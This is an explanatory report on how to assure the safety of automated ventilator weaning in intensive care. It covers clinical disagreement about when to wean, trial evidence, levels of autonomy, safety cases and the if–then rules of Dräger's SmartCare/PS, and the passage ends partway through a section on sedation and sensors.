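# Assuring the safety of autonomous treatment decisions in intensive care: the case of automated ventilator weaning

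## Ventilator weaning and safety assurance: the background

Mechanical ventilation uses a machine to support a patient's breathing. In intensive care, this is usually done through a tube in the windpipe. According to *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (2017), around 40% of intensive care patients are on a ventilator at any given hour, and ventilation accounts for 12% of hospital costs in the United States. Weaning means reducing that support until the patient breathes unaided and the tube is removed. Doctors and nurses mostly do this by hand, one step at a time. Some ventilators now automate part of weaning by measuring the patient's breathing and lowering the support without anyone approving each change. Newer systems use past patient records to learn when to lower it.

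Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Engineers have long done this for trains and aircraft, where they can usually specify what the machine should do. Correct weaning is harder to specify because intensive care doctors disagree about the best time and method. Anyone trying to show that an automated system weans safely therefore needs a standard other than an agreed right answer.

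### One patient, from intubation to extubation

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman has severe pneumonia, and oxygen through a mask is no longer enough. A doctor sedates her, passes a tube into her windpipe and connects it to a ventilator, which at first does nearly all the work of breathing. A senior physician most often chooses the settings, according to *Clinical practice, decision-making, and use of clinical decision support systems*, a review of 29 studies by Murali, Ni and colleagues (2024).

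By day 6 the infection is receding. The staff reduce her sedatives, and she starts to take breaths of her own. The ventilator now gives pressure support, which is extra pressure behind each breath she starts, measured in centimetres of water (cmH2O). It also maintains positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), the pressure that remains in her lungs at the end of each breath out. Once a day the staff check whether she is ready to wean. *Bridging the Gap* (Panzuti, Pisani and Nava, 2025) lists criteria that include an adequate cough, a sufficient level of consciousness, and oxygen saturation above 90% while she breathes no more than 40% oxygen with a PEEP of 8 cmH2O or less.

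Over the next days her pressure support comes down, say from 16 to 10 cmH2O. Each step requires a small decision about how far to lower it and how soon, and an automated weaning system takes over these decisions. In many hospitals, nurses make them. Rose, Blackwood and colleagues surveyed 586 intensive care units in eight European countries for *Decisional responsibility for mechanical ventilation and weaning* (2011), and found that in 55% of the units nurses lowered pressure support without consulting a doctor. In Italy and Greece, nurses rarely adjusted the ventilator alone.

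On day 10 she has a spontaneous breathing trial, a test in which she breathes with little or no help. Protocols vary. The one in *Fluid Responsiveness Is Associated with Successful Weaning after Liver Transplant Surgery* starts once the patient can tolerate a pressure support of 10, and runs for 30 minutes at a pressure of 7 with no PEEP. Staff stop a trial if the patient struggles. In *The diaphragmatic electrical activity during spontaneous breathing trial*, the signs of struggling were a breathing rate above 35 or below 6 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation under 90%, a new heart rhythm disturbance, a rise of more than 10% in heart rate or blood pressure, or agitation, sweating and breathlessness. A patient who fails goes back to more support and tries again later, but in *Predicting weaning difficulty for planned extubation patients with an artificial neural network*, a study of 3,602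 patients with planned extubations in Taiwan, about 73% came off the ventilator after their first trial (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019).

She passes. Passing does not remove the tube, though. Someone still has to judge whether she can cough, clear her own secretions and stay awake enough to protect her airway. In the liver transplant protocol this fell to the attending physician. Across the units that Rose and colleagues surveyed, doctors and nurses decided together in 71%, but doctors decided alone in 59% of Italian units and only 13% of British ones. (Nurse managers filled in the survey, and Murali and colleagues mention a Norwegian study in which nursing directors rated nurses' influence higher than physicians did, so the shared figures may be generous.)

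After staff remove the breathing tube, they monitor the patient. The extubation has failed if the patient needs the tube back within a set time. Panzuti and colleagues found that researchers use different time limits, including 48 hours, 72 hours and 7 days, which makes failure rates hard to compare across studies.

### Too late and too early

Each extra day on the ventilator puts the patient at further risk. The tube can injure the windpipe, and it interferes with swallowing and the airway's defences, so material can enter the lungs and cause pneumonia. It is also uncomfortable enough that many patients need sedatives. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* links prolonged ventilation and the over-sedation that accompanies it to delirium, drug dependence and higher mortality. The diaphragm, the main breathing muscle, weakens when the ventilator does too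 much of its work, and Panzuti and colleagues describe how it then cannot handle the load of breathing after extubation. Waiting too long can therefore make weaning harder.

The effects of removing the tube too early are more dramatic. Without the ventilator's pressure, parts of the lung can collapse, each breath takes more effort, and the heart has to work against larger swings of pressure in the chest. The throat may swell where the tube has been. If the patient lacks the reserves to cope, she tires, her oxygen falls, and the team has to put the tube back urgently. Panzuti and colleagues give an extubation failure rate of 10–20% among patients who had met all the weaning criteria and passed a breathing trial, and a mortality rate of 20–50% when extubation fails. *How should spontaneous breathing trials be performed* (Thille and Hernández, 2025) gives reintubation rates of around 10–15%,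 rising above 20% in patients who are over 65, have heart or lung disease, or have spent a long time on the ventilator. The invented patient, at 70, is in that group.

It is unclear how many of those deaths a better-timed extubation would have prevented, because patients who fail tend to be sicker to begin with. Panzuti and colleagues cite evidence that failure is associated with lower survival whatever the severity of the underlying illness. This makes sickness alone an unlikely explanation, but it does not establish how much harm the failed attempt itself causes.

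Late extubation is also harder to detect than premature extubation, because a premature one shows up as a reintubation within days, while a late one looks like a success. The best indication of how often extubation comes late is from patients who pull out their own tubes. Panzuti and colleagues report that about half of them do not need reintubation. These patients are not a representative sample, since pulling out a tube takes some strength and alertness, but the figure suggests that many patients could breathe on their own before anyone let them try. Because the reintubation rate does not measure delay, a hospital or a machine could improve its rate just by waiting longer.

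### Ventilator-free days

Researchers who test weaning methods want a single measure of both survival and time on the ventilator. They usually use ventilator-free days, the number of days within a 28-day period on which the patient is alive and off the ventilator. *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials* gives the formula 28 − *x* for a patient whose ventilation stops on day *x*. A patient who comes off the ventilator for good on day 10 scores 18, and one who dies on day 20 scores 0.

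Definitions of ventilator-free days differ in how they score patients who come off the ventilator and then die. *Challenges and limitations of using ventilator-free days as an outcome* (Bruhn, Kattan and Cavalcanti, 2024) gives a 0 to anyone who does not survive the period, while *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials* gives a 0 only to patients who die while ventilated or are still ventilated at day 28. This difference matters for a study of weaning because a patient whose tube came out too soon may die without going back on the ventilator.

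Bruhn and colleagues object mainly that the score treats death and 28 days of ventilation as equally bad, which no patient or relative would. The score also doesn't show whether a gain came from fewer deaths or shorter ventilation. If a hundred patients on a new system average one more ventilator-free day than a hundred on ordinary care, it could be that every patient survived and left the ventilator a day sooner. It could equally be that five or six more patients survived, each coming off the ventilator on day 10, and that nobody else's care changed. The two components can also move in opposite directions. Bruhn and colleagues point to a trial of steroids for severe lung injury that suggested shorter ventilation but higher mortality. Anyone reading a trial of automated weaning should therefore look at deaths and days on the ventilator separately.

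### How much the machine decides

The simplest systems display a prediction. Hsieh and colleagues' neural network used 47 facts about a patient to predict whether weaning would be simple, difficult or prolonged. It was right 77% of the time, but calling every patient "simple" would have been right about 73% of the time. More advanced systems recommend a setting, and a clinician decides whether to use it. Murali and colleagues call this kind of decision support "open-loop". In a closed loop, the device measures the patient and changes the treatment itself.

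*Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) arranges these possibilities in five levels, using a drug-dosing system as its running example. The right-hand column of this table applies the levels to weaning.

| Level | Who decides | What it would mean in weaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Humans, with no AI | Staff adjust the ventilator by hand |
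| 1 | Humans, who can see the AI's suggestion | A screen shows that the patient looks ready, or proposes a lower pressure |
| 2 | The AI, under permanent human oversight | The ventilator lowers the pressure while a clinician keeps checking |
| 3 | The AI, with a human available as backup | The ventilator lowers the pressure alone and calls for help when it meets a case it cannot handle |
| 4 | The AI, with no human backup | The ventilator weans the patient with nobody to call |

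Festor and colleagues put automated weaning at level 3. Their typical medical example of that level is a ventilator that adapts to the patient to speed up weaning, and they cite SmartCare/PS, made by the German company Dräger. Unlike the lower levels, level 3 requires the system to detect when its own output may be wrong and request human intervention.

The line between levels 2 and 3 depends as much on how closely staff supervise the system as on the software. Festor and colleagues place closed-loop drug pumps in the operating theatre at level 2 because an anaesthetist sets the target and watches throughout. By that reasoning, the same weaning ventilator could be at different levels in different hospitals, because nurse staffing varies. Rose and colleagues found that 93% of British units had one nurse for every ventilated patient, while one nurse for two patients was the most common arrangement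 in Germany, the Netherlands, Greece and Italy.

Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used a different scale with four levels. The top level includes every closed-loop system that needs no human review of each decision, so an automatic weaning ventilator is at level 4. Only 184 of the 8,532 registered AI trials in that analysis reached the top level, and 68% of those concerned blood glucose. The rest involved respiratory care, anaesthesia, blood pressure drugs and nerve stimulation. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, doubt that levels are much use and prefer to look at risk directly. They note that control shared between human and machine may be more dangerous than full automation, because people are poor at supervising a machine that usually works and at taking over when it fails.

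Automation is distinct from machine learning. Viderman, Ayazbay and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Patients with Respiratory Failure*, reviewed 37 studies and concluded that AI in ventilation is mostly used for prediction, leaving the decision to the clinician. Yet 55% of the units in the 2011 survey were already using at least one of four automated ventilation modes, including SmartCare/PS. These findings are compatible because a closed loop can run on hand-written rules, while a learned model can be limited to highlighting a number on a display.

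### From hazard to safety case

Safety engineers have a small vocabulary for this work, and one example can carry all of it.

A hazard is a situation that could lead to patient harm. The hazard considered here is that the ventilator keeps lowering pressure support while the patient is tiring. McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and they consider two ways it can fail. The system's estimate of the patient's condition may be wrong, perhaps because the oxygen probe has slipped off her finger, or the estimate may be accurate and the decision still bad. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance from the US medical device regulator, the FDA, adds hazards that automation itself creates. One is automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine without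 checking, as when a nurse sees a restless patient and assumes that the ventilator would have raised an alarm if anything were wrong.

A safety requirement states what the system must do to control the hazard. Borrowing two of the stopping criteria for a breathing trial, it might read: if the breathing rate stays above 35 a minute for two minutes, or oxygen saturation falls below 90%, the ventilator shall stop lowering support, return to the last level the patient tolerated and sound an alarm. (The two minutes are invented.)

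Verification checks that the system meets the requirement. Engineers connect the ventilator to an artificial lung, simulate 36 breaths a minute and time the response. They also test 34 breaths a minute, a noisy signal and a disconnected sensor, and the requirement determines the correct response in every test.

Validation means checking whether the requirement was the right one: whether a ventilator that meets it protects real patients from exhaustion without holding back those who could be weaned faster. Bench testing cannot determine where the limit on breathing rate should be. One patient may be worn out at 30 breaths a minute, while another may reach 38 because she has just woken up frightened.

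A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In the example, the top claim might be that automatic reduction of pressure support is acceptably safe for adults in a unit with one nurse per patient. The levels below would set out the hazards, the requirement for each, the bench results and any clinical evidence. Because the claim specifies the setting, the argument would not automatically apply to a unit where each nurse has three patients. McDermid and colleagues admit that their method does not specify precisely how much evidence is enough. Researchers in York and Bradford have developed part of such an argument for a system that predicts readiness for extubation.

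Automated weaning is hard to validate because validation needs a statement of correct behaviour. McDermid and colleagues see this as a general problem with autonomous systems, whose objectives people can often define only in part. Festor and colleagues describe it for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure, where there is no "gold standard" treatment and a doctor's aims may conflict. For weaning, the review *Ventilator-induced lung injury* calls the spontaneous breathing trial the gold standard for assessing readiness. But at least one in ten patients who pass the trial go back on the ventilator, and the trial doesn't show how quickly to lower support in the days before it. Tom Lawton, an intensive care consultant in Bradford who always ends up switching off his own unit's automated weaning system, says in the University of York's *Who decides when AI is safe enough?* that there is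 "no surefire method" for finding the best time to wean a patient.

The outcome does not show whether the decision was right, either. If the invented patient's tube comes out on day 10 and stays out, nobody can tell whether day 8 would have done as well. If it goes back in on day 11, day 12 might have worked, or she might have failed whenever they tried. An engineer can prove that the ventilator stopped at 36 breaths a minute, but has no standard against which to check its decision to go from 12 to 10.

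## Why clinicians do not agree on the right moment to wean

Intensive care doctors agree on the outline of weaning. They check each patient at least once a day for signs of readiness, give a patient who looks ready a spontaneous breathing trial, and stop the trial if the patient struggles. They disagree about how ready a patient must be, which kind of trial to use and for how long, and how many failed extubations a unit should tolerate. Anyone who programs a ventilator to wean patients has to settle all of these questions.

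### The agreed outline, and how often staff follow it

Daily checking has the strongest support. Panzuti and colleagues credit it with shorter ventilation and better survival to discharge. Thille and Hernández report that guidelines call for a breathing trial before extubating anyone ventilated for at least 24 hours.

Official guidance on breathing trials is tentative. Guideline Central's *Spontaneous Breathing Trials for Liberation From Adult Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) lists four recommendations, all conditional, from the *AARC Clinical Practice Guideline* that Roberts, Goodfellow and colleagues (2024) wrote for the American Association for Respiratory Care. One is to assess patients in a standardised way and, where appropriate, complete a breathing trial before noon each day. The panel rated the evidence for it as very low in certainty. The *Saudi Guideline for Mechanical Ventilation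 in Adults* also recommends breathing trials under a protocol only conditionally.

Clinicians are even less strict in practice. WEAN SAFE, the largest study of weaning practice, followed 5,869 patients in 481 units who had spent at least two days on a ventilator (Pham, Heunks and colleagues, 2023, *Weaning from mechanical ventilation in intensive care units across 50 countries*). Of those who eventually came off it, 31.4% never had a formal breathing trial. For about one patient in five, the first attempt at separation was simply to remove the breathing tube.

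Timing varied just as much. Pham and colleagues counted patients as eligible for weaning once they needed less than 50% oxygen, a PEEP below 10 cmH2O and little or no medication to maintain blood pressure. Half the patients who had a separation attempt had it within a day of becoming eligible, but 22.4% waited five days or more. In *Removal of ventilator breathing tube is delayed for some patients*, Malcom describes University of Michigan research in which one patient in three stayed connected to the breathing tube after a successful breathing trial.

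Pham and colleagues accept that clinical reasons could explain at least some of these delays. For example, a patient may be waiting for an operation, or may breathe well but be unable to protect her airway. They also found that patients under moderate or deep sedation on the day they became eligible were more likely to wait, and that patients who waited longer were more likely never to wean.

It is tempting to conclude that lighter sedation and earlier attempts would fix the problem, but staff may have sedated some patients more deeply, and waited longer, because those patients were doing badly in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. Pham and colleagues themselves cite a trial that randomly assigned 700 patients to light sedation or none and found no difference in ventilator-free days. (That trial compared light sedation with none, so it does not settle what deep sedation does.)

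### Where the thresholds differ

Published criteria for starting a breathing trial are similar, but small differences can change whether a patient counts as ready. Panzuti and colleagues allow up to 40% oxygen and require an adequate level of consciousness. The Dutch criteria in the trial protocol *Weaning from invasive ventilation with levosimendan (WEANLESS)* allow up to 50% and set limits on breathing rate, heart rate and blood pressure, but do not require alertness. A drowsy patient on 45% oxygen with a PEEP of 8 is therefore ready under the Dutch criteria but fails the oxygen and consciousness requirements of Panzuti and colleagues.

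Pham and colleagues deliberately left consciousness out of their criteria for readiness to wean. Staff control sedation, so if drowsy patients counted as "not ready", delays caused by sedatives would not show up in the statistics. Including consciousness is also reasonable, since a patient who cannot stay awake may not keep her airway clear once the tube is out. A ventilator that starts breathing trials automatically needs a rule for whether drowsy patients qualify.

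Clinicians disagree even about the tools meant to help them judge readiness, such as the rapid shallow breathing index. This index divides the breathing rate by the size of each breath in litres, so a high value means quick, small breaths. Roberts and colleagues suggest that clinicians don't need it to decide whether a patient is ready for a breathing trial, but a large clinical trial published the following year used an index above 100 as one of its signs that a patient was not ready.

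### Trials of the breathing trial

Clinicians run breathing trials in two main ways. They can leave the patient on the ventilator with a low level of pressure support, or disconnect her and give oxygen through a T-shaped tube (T-piece), so that she does all the work of breathing herself. The T-piece trial is closer to breathing after extubation. Pressure support makes the trial easier, and physiologists have measured the difference. According to Thille and Hernández, a supported trial significantly underestimates the work of breathing that the patient will face after extubation.

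Large randomised trials have not found that the easier test lets through more patients who then fail. Thille and Hernández describe one with 1,153 patients that compared 30 minutes on a pressure support of 8 cmH2O with two hours on a T-piece. More patients in the pressure support group came off the ventilator after their first test and stayed off for 72 hours, and reintubation rates were the same. The tests differed in both type and length, so the trial can't show which mattered, and most of the patients were at low risk of failure. A second trial enrolled 969 patients at high risk and tested both groups for about an hour. Again, more of the pressure support group came off the ventilator within a day, with no significant difference in reintubation, but ventilator-free days at day 28 were similar.

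Burns, Sadeghirad and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative effectiveness of alternative spontaneous breathing trial techniques*, pooled 40 randomised trials with 6,716 patients. Successful extubation was 6% more likely after a breathing trial with pressure support than after one with a T-piece. If 80 of every 100 patients succeeded with the T-piece, about 85 would succeed with pressure support. The estimate for reintubation was less certain. If 10 in 100 patients went back on the ventilator after a T-piece trial, plausibly 9 to 12 would after a pressure support trial. Burns and colleagues say it is unknown which technique best balances successful extubation against reintubation.

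The FAST trial added to the uncertainty. *Frequency of Screening and Spontaneous Breathing Trial Techniques* (2024) reports on 797 patients in 23 North American units. The researchers varied both how often staff screened patients for readiness (once a day or more often) and whether the breathing trial used pressure support or a T-piece. They measured the time until a patient was off the ventilator and had stayed off for 48 hours.

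| Median days to successful extubation | Pressure support trial | T-piece trial |
|---|---|---|
| Screening once a day | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Screening more often | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Neither the frequency of screening nor the type of breathing trial made a significant difference overall, but patients who had both frequent screening and the easier test, a pressure support trial, took the longest to come off the ventilator. Among patients who had pressure support trials, those screened more often reached successful extubation at about 70% of the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 50% to 96%). The researchers had not expected this, and it may be partly chance. A designer who built both features into a weaning program, expecting each to get patients off the ventilator sooner, would have chosen the combination that was slowest in the study.

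Thille and Hernández, who each led one of the clinical trials they discuss, conclude that pressure support without PEEP should be the first choice for a breathing trial. Their letter appeared seven months after the FAST results and does not mention those results. The American Thoracic Society and the American College of Chest Physicians also prefer some pressure support, at 5 to 8 cmH2O, but their recommendation is conditional. Roberts and colleagues suggest that staff can run the breathing trial with or without pressure support. The Dutch protocol, which is meant to standardise weaning across hospitals, permits pressure support, a T-piece or continuous pressure with no extra help on each breath, for 30 minutes or longer.

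Whether to add PEEP is also unsettled. In one trial that Thille and Hernández describe, patients given a pressure support of 8 with a PEEP of 5 came off the ventilator sooner than those given a pressure support of 5 and no PEEP, without more reintubations. Most of the patients were at low risk, and no large trial has tested the easier settings on high-risk patients.

In patients with brain injuries, the choice of breathing trial may not matter much. Currents' *Spontaneous Breathing Trials as Predictors of Extubation Outcomes in Neurocritical Care* (2026) describes an analysis of 839 such patients in which neither the type nor the length of the trial affected the likelihood of extubation failure. The patients were not randomly assigned to a technique, though, so doctors may have given the harder trial to patients they expected to pass.

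Researchers are even studying what to do in the hour after a patient passes a breathing test. The trial-tracking site Syfrah lists a trial that began in February 2026 and aims to enrol 4,000 patients. Half will rest for an hour on their previous ventilator settings before extubation, and the other half will be extubated immediately.

### Does the mode of support matter?

Doctors also disagree about which kind of partial support is best in the days before a breathing trial. Pressure support adds the same pressure to each breath, however hard the patient is working. Proportional assist adds more when the patient makes more effort, which should keep the breathing muscles in use without exhausting them. Earlier pooled studies suggested that proportional assist shortened ventilation.

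Bosma and colleagues (2025), in *Proportional-Assist Ventilation for Minimizing the Duration of Mechanical Ventilation*, compared proportional assist with pressure support in 573 patients at 23 hospitals in seven countries. All the patients could manage on partial support but were not yet ready to come off the ventilator. Staff adjusted proportional assist to keep the patient's muscular effort in a normal range, and pressure support to keep breathing rate and breath size within limits. Both groups had the same daily check for readiness and the same T-piece trial.

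In the trial by Bosma and colleagues, the median time to successful liberation, meaning alive and off the ventilator for seven days, was 7.3 days with proportional assist and 6.8 days with pressure support (P = 0.58). Reintubation rates were 22.2% and 23.3%, and 90-day mortality was 29.6% and 26.6%. These results do not prove that the two modes are equal, because the trial had enough patients to detect a difference of about 1.8 days but could easily have missed a benefit of half a day. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 3 days in favour of proportional assist to 3.5 days in favour of pressure support.

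They suggest that a systematic approach may matter more than the mode. This is plausible, since both groups followed strict rules for adjusting support and testing readiness. But the trial had no ordinary-care group, so it could not test the idea. If they are right, an automated system might help simply by being methodical, whichever rules it follows.

### Monday and Tuesday

Larger trials could settle some of these questions, but they could not identify the best moment to extubate any one patient. If a patient is extubated on Tuesday, no one can observe what would have happened had the tube come out on Monday. Randomised trials compare groups instead. A trial could show, for example, that earlier extubation shortens ventilation by a day on average and leads to three more reintubations per hundred patients, but it would not show which patients were extubated at the wrong time.

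Pham and colleagues found that nearly two thirds of the patients who had an attempt at separation were off the ventilator within a day of the first attempt. They write that this might reflect good practice, but that it doesn't show how many patients could have succeeded earlier.

In their trial of proportional assist, Bosma and colleagues wanted only patients who still needed the ventilator, so they tested people whom staff did not expect to come off it for at least another 24 hours. They report, from a separate analysis, that 25% of enrolled patients passed a breathing trial and were then extubated quickly and safely. In the trial's own flow chart, 124 of 722 enrolled patients (17%) left the study because they had passed a breathing trial or been extubated. By either figure, experienced staff had underestimated a sizeable minority of their patients, and they found out only because a research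 protocol made them check.

A reintubation rate of zero may be a bad sign. In a hypothetical example, two units each treat 100 similar patients. Unit A waits until every patient is strong before extubating, and none needs reintubation. Unit B extubates earlier and has to reintubate ten patients, but its patients still average two fewer days of ventilation, even counting the extra time for those ten. Unit A has avoided ten reintubations by adding 200 patient-days of ventilation, or 20 days for each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a failed extubation is and how harmful each added day is. Two doctors who accept all the same figures can still disagree, because one minds an emergency reintubation more than the other does.

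Observed rates of extubation failure give little guidance on what rate is acceptable, because studies differ in their patients and definitions. Hsieh and colleagues recorded failure in 5.1% of planned extubations in Taiwan. In WEAN SAFE, 13.7% of extubated patients went back on the ventilator, and 29.5% of those died in intensive care. Bosma and colleagues had rates above 22%, but they excluded patients who were ready to come off the ventilator and counted reintubations over seven days. Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes*, warn that the same differences can make one prediction model look better than another.

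### When a model and the usual criteria disagree

Hornick (2026), in *Machine learning finds patients with high-risk extubation failure*, reports on a model that researchers presented at the October 2026 meeting of the American College of Chest Physicians. Among ventilated adults who underwent extubation, the model rated 18.7% as high risk even though they met the traditional bedside criteria for low risk. We cannot tell from this percentage alone whether the criteria pass many patients who are in danger or the model raises many false alarms.

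All of these patients had their tubes removed, so their outcomes can be compared. If 20% of the flagged patients needed the tube back within 72 hours, against 6% of the other low-risk patients, the model would have picked up something that the criteria missed. If the two rates were about equal, its warnings would not help predict which patients need the tube back. A fair comparison needs patients who were not in the model's training data, preferably from another hospital, and a definition of failure fixed in advance.

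Testing the model also requires doctors who have not seen its rating. If they see "high risk" and wait, or give the patient extra breathing support through a mask, some of the predicted failures will never happen and the model will look wrong. *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (Kildal, 2026) describes the usual solution, a "silent" trial in which the model runs in the background on real patients and nobody acts on its predictions.

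Even if the model passes that test, four out of five flagged patients in the example would still have done well, and keeping all of them on the ventilator for another day might harm more people than it helped. To learn whether clinicians should act on the warning, researchers would have to randomise flagged patients to extubation as usual or to either a delay or preventive mask ventilation, which Thille and Hernández report reduces reintubation in high-risk patients. Such trials are scarce. Kildal cites a count of 86 randomised evaluations of machine learning in real clinical settings, across all of medicine, up to 2024.

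### What developers use in place of a right answer

No reference gives the correct moment to wean, so developers and researchers judge automated systems against six other standards.

- A written protocol, like the one inside SmartCare. Engineers can check on a test bench, step by step, that the machine does what the protocol requires. They cannot learn from this whether the protocol is any good, and the FAST trial is a warning that sensible rules can combine badly.
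- Patient outcomes, as in the ACTiVE trial of a more fully automated mode called INTELLiVENT-ASV. A randomised trial can show that patients on the machine did better or worse on average than patients under ordinary care. It cannot pick out which decisions were mistakes, and a few hundred patients are too few to reveal a rare but deadly one.
- Past clinicians' decisions, from which researchers in York and Bradford built their model of readiness for extubation. Close agreement means that the system behaves much as experienced staff did, which is useful for catching bizarre advice. But if those staff tended to wait too long, a system that copies them perfectly will also wait too long.
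- A numerical reward, which gives points for results such as survival or good oxygen levels. It lets developers compare whole treatment policies on thousands of recorded cases, as the makers of VentPilot did for ventilator settings. The score depends on how somebody chose to weigh those results, and it remains an estimate from old records: Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that no patient in the study had been assigned to treatment guided by the system.
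- A list of agreed dangerous decisions, the approach that researchers took with the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis. Doctors who would argue all day about the best treatment can often agree that certain choices are reckless, and a tester can count how often the system makes them. A clean result covers only the dangers on the list, and a patient who spends three needless days on a ventilator may never trigger an entry.
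- Expert opinion. Specialists can judge a case that no rule anticipated and take into account things that never reach the patient's record. They also disagree with one another, and the patients who passed a breathing trial a day or more ahead of expectations show that they can be wrong together.

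## SmartCare: a ventilator that follows written weaning rules

SmartCare/PS is a software weaning protocol that Dräger offers on its Evita ventilators. It raises and lowers pressure support (the "PS" in the name) by fixed if–then rules and runs a breathing trial once the support is low enough. If the patient passes, it displays a message suggesting that staff consider separating them from the ventilator, but it does not remove the tube. The rules come from expert opinion, physiological studies and clinical trials, according to *Automating the weaning process with advanced closed-loop systems* (Burns, Lellouche and Lessard, 2008).

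SmartCare is an old product but still current. The Romanian edition of Dräger's guide to ventilation modes, posted in April 2026, has a chapter on it (Dräger, 2026). The guide doesn't show how many intensive care units use SmartCare, and neither does the European survey's 2011 figure, because it covers four automated modes together.

### Three measurements, eight labels

Before a session, a clinician enters the patient's weight, the type of breathing tube and humidifier, and whether the patient has a neurological disorder or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The ventilator then tracks the patient's breathing rate, tidal volume (the size of each breath) and carbon dioxide level at the end of each exhalation. The carbon dioxide level roughly indicates whether the patient is breathing enough to clear the gas from the blood.

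Every two to five minutes, the software averages the three measurements and gives her breathing one of eight labels. The table shows the rules for an adult over 55 kg without COPD or a neurological disorder. It combines the 2008 description with a later one in *Use of Maximum End-Tidal CO2 Values to Improve End-Tidal CO2 Monitoring Accuracy* (Galia, Brimioulle and colleagues, 2011). Carbon dioxide is in millimetres of mercury (mmHg) and pressure support is in cmH2O.

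| Label | Breathing pattern | Change in pressure support |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ventilation | Rate 15–30 a minute, tidal volume above 300 ml, carbon dioxide below 55 | None at first, then down 2 or 4 after 15, 30 or 60 minutes |
| Tachypnoea (fast breathing) | Rate 30–36, the rest normal | Up 2 or 4 |
| Severe tachypnoea | Rate above 36, tidal volume normal | Up 4 |
| Insufficient ventilation | Rate not low, but tidal volume too small or carbon dioxide too high | Up 2 or 4 |
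| Hypoventilation | Rate below 15, tidal volume normal, carbon dioxide above 55 | Up 4 |
| Central hypoventilation | Rate below 15, tidal volume too small, carbon dioxide above 55 | None |
| Hyperventilation | Rate below 15, carbon dioxide not high | Down 4 |
| Unexplained hyperventilation | Rate above 30, tidal volume normal, carbon dioxide below 20 | None |

The limits are higher for some patients, at 34 breaths a minute for those with a neurological disorder and a carbon dioxide level of 65 for those with COPD. An alarm calls staff to the bedside after three consecutive labels of fast breathing, central hypoventilation or unexplained hyperventilation.

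Blood oxygen is not one of the three measurements. Clinicians set the inspired oxygen and the PEEP themselves. Dräger's *SmartCare PS Instructions for Use Supplement for Evita XL* (2010) recommends a separate blood oxygen monitor, so that an alarm sounds if too little support lets the level fall.

The breathing trial starts automatically when support has reached its minimum, breathing is normal and PEEP is 5 cmH2O or less. The minimum support is 7 cmH2O for a patient with a tube through the mouth and a heated humidifier. It is higher with a moisture-trapping filter, which makes breathing harder. The trial lasts one hour, or two if the session began with support of 20 cmH2O or more.

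### A morning on SmartCare

Take the invented 70-year-old woman with pneumonia again. She weighs 62 kg, and has a tube through the mouth, a heated humidifier and a PEEP of 5. At 9:00 her pressure support is 15, and she averages 22 breaths a minute of 430 ml each, with exhaled carbon dioxide at 40. The label is normal ventilation. (The clock times here are invented, but the waits and the sizes of the steps are within the published rules.)

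At 9:30 the ventilator lowers her support to 13. Her breathing rate rises to 25, which is still normal, so at 10:00 it lowers the support to 11. Five minutes later she is averaging 33 breaths a minute. Her tidal volume and carbon dioxide are fine, so the ventilator labels her breathing tachypnoea and immediately raises the support back to 13. A nurse suctions mucus from the tube, and the patient's rate settles at 24.

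The ventilator tries 11 again at 10:40, and this time she copes. It goes to 9 at 11:10 and to 7 at 11:40. A few minutes later the breathing trial begins. Partway through, one reading is 31 breaths a minute, but the trial continues because the rules allow up to two such lapses. At about 12:45 the screen shows "Consider Separation".

SmartCare has been adjusting the woman's pressure support all morning without anyone touching the setting. A clinician still has to decide whether to remove her breathing tube. Until then, SmartCare keeps adjusting her support and raises it if she deteriorates.

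### Checking the rules in advance

If her family later asks why the ventilator cut her support at 10:00, the complete answer is that her breathing rate, tidal volume and carbon dioxide were all within limits and the waiting time had passed. According to Dräger, the ventilator keeps a journal of each session, displays the labels alongside the trends, and marks in its logbook any change a user made to the support. Staff can download the session data.

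Testers can also check the rules before the ventilator treats a patient. The limits divide breathing rate into four bands, tidal volume into two and carbon dioxide into three, which makes 24 combinations. Testers can simulate each combination on an artificial lung and compare the ventilator's response with the rule. Testing sequences of these combinations takes more work, because the size of each step and the wait before it depend on what came earlier.

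Some problems can be found by reading the published rules. If a patient's breaths are both slow and small but her exhaled carbon dioxide reads below 55, the 2011 table classifies this as hyperventilation, so the ventilator would lower her support. The 2008 table has no row for this combination. The published descriptions also differ on what counts as slow. The limit is 15 breaths a minute in both tables, but 12 in an example in the text of the 2008 paper and in a Melbourne trial. A tester would therefore need Dräger's specification for the exact software version. Still, a clinician can read these rules, object to one and propose a replacement.

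Researchers can even use patient recordings to calculate what a changed rule would do. Galia and colleagues, partly funded by Dräger, took recordings from 36 patients on SmartCare and replaced the average carbon dioxide reading in each period with the highest one. This changed 49 of 3,137 labels (1.6%), including 28 that went from normal to insufficient ventilation. The method identifies which decisions would differ, but not whether patients would have done better. Researchers also cannot use it to trace the consequences very far, since a different level of support would have changed the patient's next breaths.

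The records are reliable only if staff enter accurate information. Dräger's *Ventilation Mini Manual* says that therapists who want a different minimum level of support can enter "wrong" specifications, for example a tracheostomy (a tube through the front of the neck) for a patient with a tube through the mouth. The ventilator would then follow its rules for a tracheostomy, and anyone reading the log afterwards would have to work out that the wrong entry was deliberate.

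### Sedation, sensors and excluded patients

The rules respond to breathing patterns, and the same pattern can have different causes. Burns, Lellouche and Lessard warn that sedation can slow a struggling patient's breathing into the normal range, so SmartCare lowers her support. Agitation can make a frightened patient breathe fast, so the ventilator gives her support she does not need.

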